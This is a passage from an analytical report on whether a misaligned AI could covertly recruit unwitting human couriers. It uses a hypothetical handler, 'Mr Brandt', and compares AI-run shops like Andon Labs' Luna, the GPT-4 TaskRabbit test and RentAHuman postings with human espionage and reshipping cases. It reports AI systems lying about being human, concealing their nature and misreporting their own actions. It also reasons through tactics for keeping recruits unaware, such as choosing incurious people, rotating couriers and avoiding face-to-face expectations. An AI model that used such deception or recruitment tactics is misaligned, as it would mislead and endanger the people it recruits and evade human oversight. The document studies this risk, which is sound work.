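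Attacks on computers show what cheap, tireless software adds when criminals use it. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also "noisy", which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

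These findings may soon be out of date. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in leading models had changed the risks for all organisations.

The finding about cost applies fairly well to dealing with people, at least for first approaches and routine messages. The finding that the methods are not new also applies, since false employers and small trial tasks are much older than AI. An AI can try thousands of passwords in the time a person tries one, but speed matters less when the AI depends on Ilse, who still takes one envelope a week by train.

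Persistence may even be a disadvantage, because people, unlike servers, can become suspicious after repeated attempts and warn each other. Someone who has twice refused Mr Brandt's offer may well report the third message. Mass recruitment is also hard to keep secret, since everyone who says no has seen the offer, whereas a failed attempt to break into a computer may leave only a line in a log that nobody reads.

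An attacker who gets into a network once may be able to copy everything valuable that night, but an AI trying to keep Ilse has to succeed again every week. The NCSC's evidence is therefore more relevant to an AI that needs a single errand done than to one that needs a courier for three years.

### Longer ignorance or a larger operation

Of the claimed advantages, prompt and patient answers to doubts seem most likely to prolong a person's ignorance. There is direct evidence that people accept such answers from an AI, though only over a week and with little at stake. Supporting personas might help in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested whether a second invented colleague makes the first more credible. Keeping personas separate does nothing to prolong Ilse's own ignorance, and a warm manner probably does little in a relationship that consists of delivery instructions.

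Low cost mainly widens the operation, but it could also let an AI be more selective about whom it keeps. Managers in the scam compounds drop targets who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because trust takes so much labour to build. An AI that could approach thousands of people cheaply might likewise keep only the incurious ones. Its remaining couriers would then stay unaware for longer than most people would, even if the AI were no better at deceiving anyone. But it would also leave behind many doubters who had kept its messages.

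Cheap recruitment also shortens the time any one person has to stay unaware. Instead of relying on Ilse for two and a half years, an AI could use thirty couriers for a month each. It would no longer need an unusually trusting employee, but thirty people would know about the locker, and any of them could work out its purpose, even long after leaving.

Thirty couriers working a month each provide two and a half years of deliveries, but no evidence that an AI can keep anyone unaware for more than a month. Similarly, a model's ability to hold hundreds of conversations at once does not show how long any of them would last.

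## AI systems that have hired people so far

The best-known case of an AI getting a stranger to do a job dates from 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

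A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, so the test is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone. The worker guessed the truth within a few messages and dropped the suspicion after one lie. But a CAPTCHA takes less than a minute, and a worker with other jobs waiting had little reason to ask further. AI agents have since hired people for weeks or months, and some of those people have described what they noticed.

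### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests whether AI can run businesses, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, set the prices and designed a logo of a smiling moon. Luna ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a faster and more easily confused Google model for its voice.

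*AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, NBC News Clone's copy of an April 2026 NBC News report, describes the hiring. Luna wrote a job advertisement and posted it on Indeed. By its own count, more than 100 people applied. It interviewed about 20 by video call with its camera off, and hired two. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes.

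Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, it replied that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. That may not be the real cause, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong and Luna's accounts of other matters were unreliable. But the reason it gave is an ordinary commercial one, which suggests that an AI may conceal what it is just to fill a vacancy, without any sinister goal.

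### What the applicants and workers noticed

Several applicants were wary of the interview, and one could not understand why Luna would not show its face. The press accounts do not give the number of the 20 who still thought they had spoken to a person when they hung up.

Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, was suspicious before the call because he had seen many AI scams on Indeed. He told NBC News that the interview left him impressed, "a little jarred and very surprised", because an AI had hired him. He therefore seems to have known before his first shift that his employer was an AI. By opening day, a chalkboard outside advertised the shop as the first run by an AI, so no employee could have stayed unaware for long.

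The painter of the shop's mural took longer to find out that the client was an AI. Luna contacted several local sign painters through Yelp, sent them pictures of the moon and chose one. The painter told NBC that the job "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna. They avoided AI on principle and found the experience demoralising, but they finished the mural. They asked NBC not to name them, for fear that Luna might retaliate.

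At least one person who strongly objected to working for an AI carried on after finding out. This is only one case, and an easy one, because the job, a moon on a wall, was legal and unlikely to harm anyone. If Ilse discovered that Mr Brandt was a machine, she might also finish the week's deliveries. She would probably worry much more about the ministry stamp than about working for a machine.

The painter seems to have become suspicious because they expected to get to know the owner. That was part of why they liked painting signs for local businesses, and this owner was never straightforward with them. Ilse does not expect to get to know anyone at Harbour Documents. A principal that wants people to stay unaware would do better to offer work in which nobody expects to meet the client. Russia's recruiters offer this kind of work on Telegram.

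Luna itself sometimes led people to expect a meeting in person. In an email to another artist, it offered to "come by the studio", which it could not do. If Mr Brandt suggested a coffee, he would have to cancel, and Ilse might remember the second or third cancellation.

### Lapses, and the people who made up for them

Before the shop opened, an NBC reporter called Luna, which said it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the shop, though the shop does not sell tea. Minutes later Luna retracted the story by email and admitted that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". Andon Labs blamed the voice system and began communicating with Luna in writing instead. But Luna also falsely told NBC by email that it had signed the lease.

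Other mistakes were practical. The Next Web reported that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a drop-down menu.

Luna was sometimes unreachable, although constant, inexpensive attention is supposed to be an AI's great advantage as a handler. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the human employee to take money. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sometimes failed to reply, and the mugs they finally bought arrived broken. If Mr Brandt were offline when Ilse wrote that a guard had questioned her, she would be left to worry for as long as she would with an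 overworked officer.

People at Andon Labs made up for many of these weaknesses. They opened Luna's bank and email accounts, built the system it ran on and approved large purchases. One of them had to sign the three-year lease, because some of the documents required a handwritten signature and a notary. Luna also booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and expected an employee named Leah Stamm to be there, without asking whether anyone was free.

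Luna did not legally employ anybody either. Andon Labs employs the staff and guarantees their pay and legal protection (Fortune, 2026). An applicant who looked up the employer would find a real company with real founders, but would find no such company behind Harbour Documents if an AI ran it on its own.

It is hard to measure how much Luna did unaided. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post replying to sceptics, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to ask "the Board" when it got stuck. It told Sherwood News that it sent major decisions, such as changes to opening hours, to the board for approval. These accounts fit what Andon Labs' staff have described, but Luna also wrongly took credit for signing a lease, so its own statements should not be the main evidence of its independence.

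A smaller experiment also had a human sponsor, the journalist Evan Ratliff. Tangermann, writing for the website Futurism, described how Ratliff staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with AI agents and remained its only human. In *Welcome Aboard*, an episode of Ratliff's podcast, the company hires a person to work 20 hours a week. An AI agent sent her a contract with an unusual clause that allowed the firm to record all its calls and meetings for a company podcast, but she signed it within two hours.

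### The forgotten attendance policy

By August Luna had hired at least three people, one of whom had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The handbook Luna had written called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

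An Andon Labs employee told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found the policy and proposed a warning. It recommended dismissal only after the employee pointed out that formal conversations had already taken place. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Accounts differ on how strict Luna had been until then. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, while TechFeed's summary suggests that Luna let most of the lateness pass.

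The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at this point, although The Next Web still listed Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs then gave the same situation to seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models tended to be the most consistent. These replays tested what a model does when given the evidence, whereas Luna's main failure was not looking for it.

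Such forgetting would do more harm to a principal with nobody to remind it. In the week-long trust experiment, people readily forgave an agent that forgot a name, but forgetting a procedure can damage the operation. If Mr Brandt lost the note telling him to change lockers every month, Ilse might not notice, and envelopes would keep turning up in the same locker until somebody else noticed. An AI that wrote better notes, or checked them on a schedule, could avoid much of this, so the memory failures of the one system in the shop don't establish a permanent limit.

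Luna was no stricter when it looked for a replacement. It recommended hiring an applicant who gave several reasons for concern, and all 21 replays across the seven models first recommended hiring the applicant too. The models treated frequent job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's behaviour, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs had by then insisted on at least one reference, so the applicant did not get the job.

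To keep only incurious couriers, an AI would have to choose them carefully. The models in these replays did not, but nobody had asked them to look for discretion, and most became more cautious after one reminder.

The shop was also running out of money. 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in TIME, put its bank balance at $61,186 in August, five months after it started with $100,000. At that rate the money would last about 13 months in all. Luna has since moved to a much stronger model. A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the shop's screen with the name Claude Fable 5.2 and the figure $26,247.21, which may be the remaining balance.

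Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made an offer, according to Fortune. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, wrote that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

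That shelf is a bad sign for a principal that wants to stay hidden, because people enjoy telling stories about a boss's ridiculous instructions, and each story gives another listener a chance to work out what the boss is. Ilse might never suspect Mr Brandt of espionage and still tell her friends about the day he sent her to a locker that did not exist.

### When people exploit the AI

Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, shows that an intermediary can also exploit the principal, although comparisons with espionage usually treat the intermediary as the vulnerable one. To test how well a model could work for days or weeks without human intervention, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. The first phase, in 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

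Claudius lost money. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added better tools for tracking customers and stock. Most of the loss-making weeks then disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agents worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

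Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a similar machine in their office into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

These people knew they were dealing with an AI, and many were probably testing what they could get away with. Ilse would not know that about Mr Brandt at first. If she found out, she could resign or call the police, but she could also keep working and invent expenses, demand double pay or claim that a parcel had vanished. This would delay exposure for as long as the arrangement suited her, but the AI would be paying a courier it could no longer trust.

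Failing to spot impostors could be more serious. An AI that accepted a stranger as a company executive might also mistake a detective using Ilse's phone for Ilse, and keep sending instructions.

People can also work for an AI without being deceived. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by August 2025. When an agent needed physical work done, such as restocking, it could ask Andon Labs to do it for a fee, and whoever filled the machine knew that the request came from the agent.

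### Postings on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Software can post a job there directly, search for workers and manage payment. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February. Most offered remote work, and only 14 required someone to be at a particular place. The median pay was $25 per worker.

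Some of the jobs resembled an intelligence service's errands. One account offered a job taking photographs tagged with their location. Another offered a job delivering a particular object to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. An automated system offered people a job telephoning a public library and reporting what they learned.

Mehta and Deshkumar classified postings by how they reached the site. People using a browser made 204 of them. Another 52 came through API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a service, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. In total, 99 postings, about a third, came through a program.

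The 99 postings did not necessarily come from AIs acting on their own. A person can write an advertisement and have a simple script post it with an API key, or tell an AI assistant to hire somebody and approve the text before it goes out. The site recorded the type of connection but not who made the decision. Account names are also weak evidence, since one account used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times.

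The postings also showed signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which is faster than most people could write them. Many postings reused the same wording, and some asked workers to send results to a web address read by software. This is decent evidence that programs posted the jobs, but an ordinary script can do all of it without any AI. A few of the addresses pointed to "localhost", which refers to whatever computer is using the address, so a worker who followed such a link would have sent the results to their own machine. Apparently nobody who understood these postings had checked them.

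The count could also be too low, because an AI operating a browser can look like any other visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call a third a lower bound. That is right for automated posting but not for autonomous AI, because they could not rule out a person behind the account in any case they found.

Workers had even less information. The site labelled the client "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. But the site, RentAHuman, advertises itself as a place where AIs hire people, so many workers probably assumed that the client might be a machine. They were less likely to know the purpose of the work or who had started the software.

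Few of the postings seem to have led to payment. The site marked 37 as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded as hired. The study gives conflicting totals. It states that 97.4% of postings were at least partly filled, but this figure apparently counts 295 filled places as 295 postings. Those 295 were about 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer, and one of the study's tables gives a lower rate of 0.8%. One author applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Other clients may have taken free work in the same way, so people may have done more tasks than there were hires.

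The median posting had 29 applications within days of the site's launch, so hiring is not limited by a lack of people willing to work for an unknown client. The site was much publicised, though, and applications may not stay this high after the first fortnight.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules to catch abusive postings, such as requests to create accounts in bulk. The rules flagged 52 postings, and the authors judged only one a false alarm. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because they wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same ones. The six kinds of abuse they list add up to only 35 postings, and they do not explain why this differs from the 51 correct flags.

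Filters of this kind may well stop crude fraud, which existed before AI hiring. Earlier research cited in the paper found abusive work in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com. But Ilse's job would pass, because "Collect an envelope and take it to an office" breaks no obvious rule. A filter strict enough to reject it would also reject most honest courier work.

### Whether an AI has to disclose what it is

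The European Union's main disclosure duty, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

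In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, including its rules for high-risk systems, a category that covers AI used in hiring. It also proposed giving existing systems more time to mark the content they generate. It did not propose changing the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Luna's practice of waiting until somebody asked would therefore not meet that duty in a job interview in Stockholm today, unless it was already obvious to the applicant that Luna was an AI.

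American rules vary by state. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. The law might apply to commissioning a mural under false pretences, but it probably does not cover a job interview or an agent that stays silent. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment and hiring decisions, but a freelancer who takes on a single errand may not count as an employee.

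These laws can change what companies build, and a model trained by its developer to answer honestly when asked is harder to use for deception. The laws would not deter an AI that was already hiding from its developer. Krook's liability gap applies here too, since only a person or company can pay a fine. The laws may even help such an AI a little, because if people get used to honest systems saying that they are AIs, Ilse may take Mr Brandt's silence as a sign that he is human.

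These cases are good evidence that an AI can find willing workers and hire them when a person or company provides the bank account and signs the lease. Johnson apparently knew that Luna was an AI before he started work, so it would be a mistake, though an easy one, to cite Luna as an AI that kept its employees from knowing what it was. The mural painter did work for Luna without knowing, but only on a single job, and found out by confronting it about whether it was an AI. GPT-4 lied when the TaskRabbit worker asked it the same question, and a misaligned AI probably would too.

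## How long unwitting people stayed unaware in documented cases

In the best-documented cases, people who unknowingly worked for a spy service or criminal gang usually did so for days or weeks. The arrangements that lasted for years ran through real organisations, where someone generally knew more than the people doing the work.

The table compares seven cases. It omits Russia's young recruits because nobody has published how long they stayed unaware. As in the Cold War record, every principal in the table was human.

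| Who | What they believed | Tasks | How long they were unaware | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two women in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, 2017 | They were filming television pranks (their account) | At least a dozen rehearsals for one of them, then the attack | Six to seven weeks | The killing and their arrest |
| Lorry drivers in Ukraine's Spiderweb operation, 2025 | They were delivering wooden cabins | One journey | Days | Drones flew out of the cabins |
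| Reshipping mules in the United States, 2010–15 and 2023 | They worked from home for a shipping company | 5 to 15 parcels on average, depending on the operation | About a month, perhaps longer | The first month's wages did not arrive |
| Americans who wrote reports for Dickson Yeo, 2015–19 | They were writing for consulting clients in Asia | One known report each | Unknown, possibly years | Unknown |
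| Contributors to the Premise app | They were doing market research for an unnamed customer | Small errands and surveys | Unknown for any individual | For some, press reports from 2021 |
| A Somali transcriber for Appen, 2015–18 | He was transcribing speech for an unnamed client | Many short recordings | He still did not know the client in 2026 | Nothing so far |
| Members of the US National Student Association, early 1950s to 1967 | Their association was independent | Ordinary student politics | A few years each; the arrangement lasted about 15 | An employee told a magazine |

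### Tasks that revealed their own purpose

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, a nerve agent, on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died about 20 minutes later. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they had thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera show.

Aisyah's brief work as a prank actress is unusually well recorded because her lawyer went through it with the chief police investigator in court. According to Associated Press' *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks*, a North Korean posing as a Japanese man called James recruited her on 5 January. She played her first pranks at a shopping mall that day for 400 ringgit, about $100. On five more days that month she earned 650 ringgit a day. She then flew to Phnom Penh and did three pranks at the airport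 for $600, followed by four more at Kuala Lumpur airport in early February, as Rappler reported. The pranks involved creeping up behind people and smearing lotion on their faces.

By the time she approached Kim, she had therefore done much the same thing at least a dozen times without anyone getting hurt. Each rehearsal could have made her suspicious, but it also made the next one seem more normal. On 7 February she wrote on Facebook that it was the last day of shooting, and added, "hopefully I will gain their trust and my contract will be extended". She posted this six days before the killing, when she had no obvious reason to prepare a defence, so it is better evidence of what she believed than anything she said after her arrest.

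Huong became involved a little earlier. A bar owner in Hanoi told Vietnamese police that a man had come in on 27 December 2016 looking for an actress, and that she had introduced him to Huong. Huong was arrested two days after the killing, when she went back to the airport, which someone who knew she had taken part in an assassination would be unlikely to do.

In August 2018 the judge, unconvinced by the women's claim of a prank, ruled that they had a case to answer, though this was not a verdict. He found evidence of a "well-planned conspiracy" and ordered them to present their defence, according to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018). BenarNews' *Malaysia* reports that he said the only purpose of a prank is fun, called the defence self-serving and thought the women's behaviour after the attack looked coordinated.

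No court reached a verdict on the murder charges. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah, and she went free on 11 March 2019. Huong pleaded guilty to causing harm by dangerous means and left prison that May, according to Malaysiakini. The Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* attributed the end of the murder charges to "backroom negotiations" between governments. The outcome is therefore poor evidence of what the women knew.

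If they told the truth, Aisyah was unaware for 39 days and Huong for about seven weeks. How long each stayed unaware depended on North Korea's timetable. Aisyah was hoping for more work, and she might well have gone on playing pranks for months if nobody had died. But the scheme also relied on men who met the women, travelled with them and were at the airport on the day. Somebody who knew what the liquid was had to handle it, and an AI would have needed to find that person.

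The lorry drivers in Operation Spiderweb had less time to become suspicious and much less to notice. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones it had hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. Drivers told Russian media that a businessman had hired them to deliver the cabins and that someone had phoned to tell them where to stop. The drones then flew out of the cabins.

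Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation took more than 18 months from planning to attack, but the drivers had to stay unaware only for the length of a journey. Delivering cabins was normal work for them, and a customer who changes the delivery point by phone is annoying but not suspicious, so the job needed no explanation. James, however, had to explain to Aisyah why she was putting lotion on strangers.

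The drivers, whose lorries an AI could presumably have booked, did only the last part of the work, after people who knew the plan had prepared the drones and cabins inside Russia. Zelensky said Ukraine had brought its helpers out of Russia before the attack, which an AI could not do. The drivers stayed behind and had to explain themselves to Russian investigators.

Both cases resemble Yudkowsky's laboratory errand more than Ilse's job. In each, the principal needed people to stay unaware until a particular day and had no use for them afterwards.

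### Reshipping mules and the missing wages

Reshipping is closer to what Ilse does. Criminals use stolen card details to buy phones, laptops and cameras, but many shops refuse to deliver to the countries where the criminals live. So the criminals advertise for people in the United States or Europe, known as mules or "drops", to receive the parcels at home and post them on. A mule applies through what looks like a shipping company's website and can usually reach the employer only through that site's messaging system.

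For *Drops for Stuff* (2015), Hao, Borgolte and colleagues worked with the FBI and US postal inspectors to analyse records from seven of these operations between 2010 and 2015. Operators used a mule for about 30 days after the first parcel. In that time the average mule forwarded between five and fifteen parcels, depending on the operation, though a few forwarded more than 50. Just before the first monthly wage was due, the operator stopped replying and deleted the mule's account.

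In messages to the operator, one mule asked on the second day when the first pay cheque would come. On day 30 the mule asked what time on Monday it would arrive, and the operator promised it by the end of the day. The mule kept posting parcels. On day 35 the mule asked again, and the operator said all the remaining parcels had to go out first. The mule asked once more on day 36 and got no answer. One operation had promised $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no proof in any of the messages that a mule was ever paid.

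The clearest chart of the 30-day pattern covers only about 50 mules at one operation. But KrebsOnSecurity (2023), journalist Brian Krebs's website, found the same pattern at a Russian service called SWAT USA Drop, after a rival allegedly hacked it. The service listed more than 1,200 mules in the United States and got rid of each one about 30 days after the first shipment. Its internal panel marked those about to go as "Going to die". Krebs also co-wrote the 2015 study, so the two accounts are not fully independent, though they use different data.

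Krebs spoke to Kareem, a mule from Maryland who had been forwarding iPads and Apple Watches for several weeks. Kareem's payday was a few days off, and he was unhappy to learn that the money would probably not come. This suggests that he had still expected to be paid, but it is harder to tell what he believed about the iPads.

The parcels gave the mules plenty of clues. They came to the mule's address but carried the name of the person whose card the criminals had stolen. The mule opened them, repacked the goods and attached a label naming a false sender. In one example, the shop's invoice listed a new PlayStation 4 at $399, while the customs form described a used one worth $90. An attentive person could have noticed something wrong with the first parcel. Krebs thought most mules wanted easy money and did not ask many questions. They may have been unwitting in that they did not know about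 the stolen cards, but some probably took care not to find out.

Outsiders sometimes led unwitting people to question what they were doing. When operators bought postage with stolen cards, post office clerks began asking mules where they had got their labels, and the mules became suspicious. The operators then banned such labels and fined criminals up to $1,000 for using them, but they still could not control what clerks asked. An AI would have the same difficulty with the guard who questioned Ilse at the station.

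Of all the cases in the table, this one depends least on what an AI lacks. No handler met the mules, and the operators managed them mostly through a website with a messaging system. But the operators had some human help. SWAT's accounts included payments to people who redirected parcels, usually by telephone, and to contractors who tested mules' honesty by sending them fake jewellery. Its owners were Russian-speaking criminals beyond the reach of American police, which helps to explain how the service lasted for almost a decade under various names and owners. Each mule lasted a month, so the service had to keep finding new ones.

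The operators dropped each mule after thirty days because a new recruit cost less than a month's pay, so that figure is little evidence of how long they could have kept one. The mules learned they had been cheated when their pay didn't arrive, which would never happen to Ilse because she gets her wages every week. Paying on time might have kept many mules working into a second or third month, but it would also have given clerks, neighbours and the police another month or two to notice the parcels.

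### Reports for clients in Asia

Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, was a Singaporean doctoral student who worked for Chinese intelligence from about 2015. He found Americans online, paid them to write reports and told them the reports were for clients in Asia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, a list of facts Yeo accepted when he pleaded guilty, describes three of these people.

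- A civilian who worked on the F-35B fighter aircraft for the US Air Force told Yeo about his money troubles in about 2015. He wrote a report and gave Yeo information about what it would mean for Japan to buy the F-35.
- A US Army officer at the Pentagon answered an advertisement for Yeo's fake consulting company, which dated from about 2018. He wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it, through the officer's wife's bank account.
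- A State Department employee wrote a report on a serving member of the US cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. Yeo had found him on a professional networking site in 2018 or 2019.

It is not public when any of them learned where the reports went. If none found out before Yeo's arrest in November 2019, the first had been unaware for about four years and the officer for up to about two. The comparison with an AI depends on how long someone kept working without knowing. The agreed facts mention only one report from each of them, and four years of not knowing means little if the person wrote one report at the beginning and then heard nothing more.

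The State Department employee told Yeo that he might lose his pension if his department found out about the work. He seems to have understood that he should not be doing it, though he was wrong about who it was for. That understanding made him less likely to ask a colleague about his new client.

Yeo himself had started as a target. After he gave a talk in Beijing, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to realize that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for them, so he remained useful even after he knew who they were. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a US court later sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

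An AI could do much of what Yeo did online. His advertisement brought in more than 400 CVs, and he estimated that 90% came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. The networking site kept suggesting more people like those he had already contacted. But Yeo also lived in the Washington area for about six months in 2019, went to think-tank events, and met the army officer several times. The officer confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. It is unclear whether the officer would have written that to a stranger, though the other two men apparently confided their money troubles to Yeo without much of a friendship.

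The plan for the officer shows that a handler may end a person's ignorance to get more from him, whether or not anyone has become suspicious. Chinese intelligence wanted classified material from the officer and offered Yeo more money if he could make him a permanent source. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019 intending to tell the officer whom he really worked for, but the authorities stopped Yeo at the airport. A consultant who believes he has commercial clients may write about Afghanistan for them, but he is unlikely to give them secret documents. Yeo was therefore ready to tell the officer the truth and give up the chance that he would go on writing harmless-looking reports for years.

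### Gig work for unnamed clients

Yeo had to invent some clients, but companies that distribute small online jobs often tell workers nothing about the client, and the workers are used to it.

Premise, a San Francisco company founded in 2013, pays people around the world through an app to answer surveys or photograph public places. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2021 that Premise had pitched its network to American defence agencies as a way to gather intelligence through unwitting workers in as many as 43 countries. Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". It tells contributors that it owns their data and will market it to third parties, which include governments. It does not tell them who the customer is, which it called normal practice in market research because knowing could bias their answers.

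By the definition used here, Premise contributors who did jobs for a military contractor were unwitting about the principal and often about the purpose as well. Premise is right that they agreed not to know who the customer was, unlike Ilse, who wrongly thinks she knows who employs her. But accepting that a government might buy a photograph did not tell them that a military contractor had asked for it.

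Some unwitting people learned that a task was dangerous without learning who wanted it. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, describes a job photographing fields near Odessa and Kyiv. Armed soldiers chased the contributor away from one field, which was next to a military checkpoint. A contractor wanted the photographs to check its satellite software, as part of research for the US Defense Department. Premise, the gig app, deleted the task. Contributors in Ukraine later faced accusations, according to IAPP, that they were Russian agents helping to target strikes, though their work had been for the United States.

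Nobody has published how long an individual contributor worked on military tasks without knowing. Premise was founded in 2013 and the story broke in 2021, but it is unclear when the company's defence work began. Word had apparently started to spread earlier. In April 2019, Premise sued a former employee, Alex Pompe, claiming that he had told the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, one of its clients, about its military and intelligence work the month before. Poulson reported that Premise's chief executive later confirmed in a court filing that the company had military and intelligence clients, and called their identities a closely guarded trade secret.

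This arrangement therefore depended on a company that did real commercial and charitable work, which made the military tasks look like its other work. It also depended on employees who knew about it, and one of them allegedly disclosed it.

One case involves Appen, an Australian company that hires people to produce data for training AI systems. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) found that Appen had $17 million of contracts with US military agencies from 2005 to 2020, including two concerning the Somali language. A Somali refugee, called Ismail in the investigation, transcribed recordings for Appen from a camp in Kenya at various times between 2015 and 2018. The platform did not even show him the project manager's name.

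Ismail and his friends asked each other why anyone would record a public meeting and pay them to type it out, but they never worked it out. The recordings were a couple of minutes long and unrelated to one another, so their content did not help. He did the work on and off for up to three years, which suggests that people can have doubts for a long time without learning what their work is for, as long as the pay is decent and nobody around them knows more.

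But the reporters could not establish whether Ismail's recordings went to the military. He may have been helping the armed forces fighting in the country he had fled, or a phone company. His case is therefore very weak evidence that a military deceived someone for three years, though it is good evidence that people will keep working without being told who the client is.

Appen had real offices and managers, and some of those managers knew about the defence work. This weakens the comparison but does not rule it out, because an AI could be a client of such a company without having to build one, much as Karnofsky imagined AIs posing as ordinary customers to rent computing power. The company would routinely keep the client's name from the workers, but it would hold the contract and payment records, and its own staff might wonder who the client was. A former manager of Appen's Somali projects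 told the reporters that he had once felt as though he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

### The National Student Association

The longest arrangement in the table lasted about 15 years. Starting in the early 1950s, the CIA secretly paid for much of the international work of the United States National Student Association, a federation of student governments at hundreds of colleges. The Soviet Union was supporting student organisations abroad, and the CIA wanted a credible American one to compete with them. It sent the money through foundations that looked like ordinary charities.

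Most of the association's members did not know that the CIA funded it. They elected officers, passed resolutions and argued about politics, as they would have done without the money. The association was older than the funding and had its own reasons to exist. Nobody sent ordinary members on errands, such as going to a locker, so they had nothing to notice.

The CIA did tell selected members of the association's leadership about the relationship, after they had signed a secrecy agreement. It had to keep telling new people because students graduated and the association elected new leaders. In 1966 the association's president, Philip Sherburne, told its fundraiser, Michael Wood, who had been puzzled that some of the foundations were outside his control. Wood took the story to the magazine *Ramparts*. The association confirmed it in February 1967, and the Johnson administration soon ended secret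 CIA support for groups of this kind.

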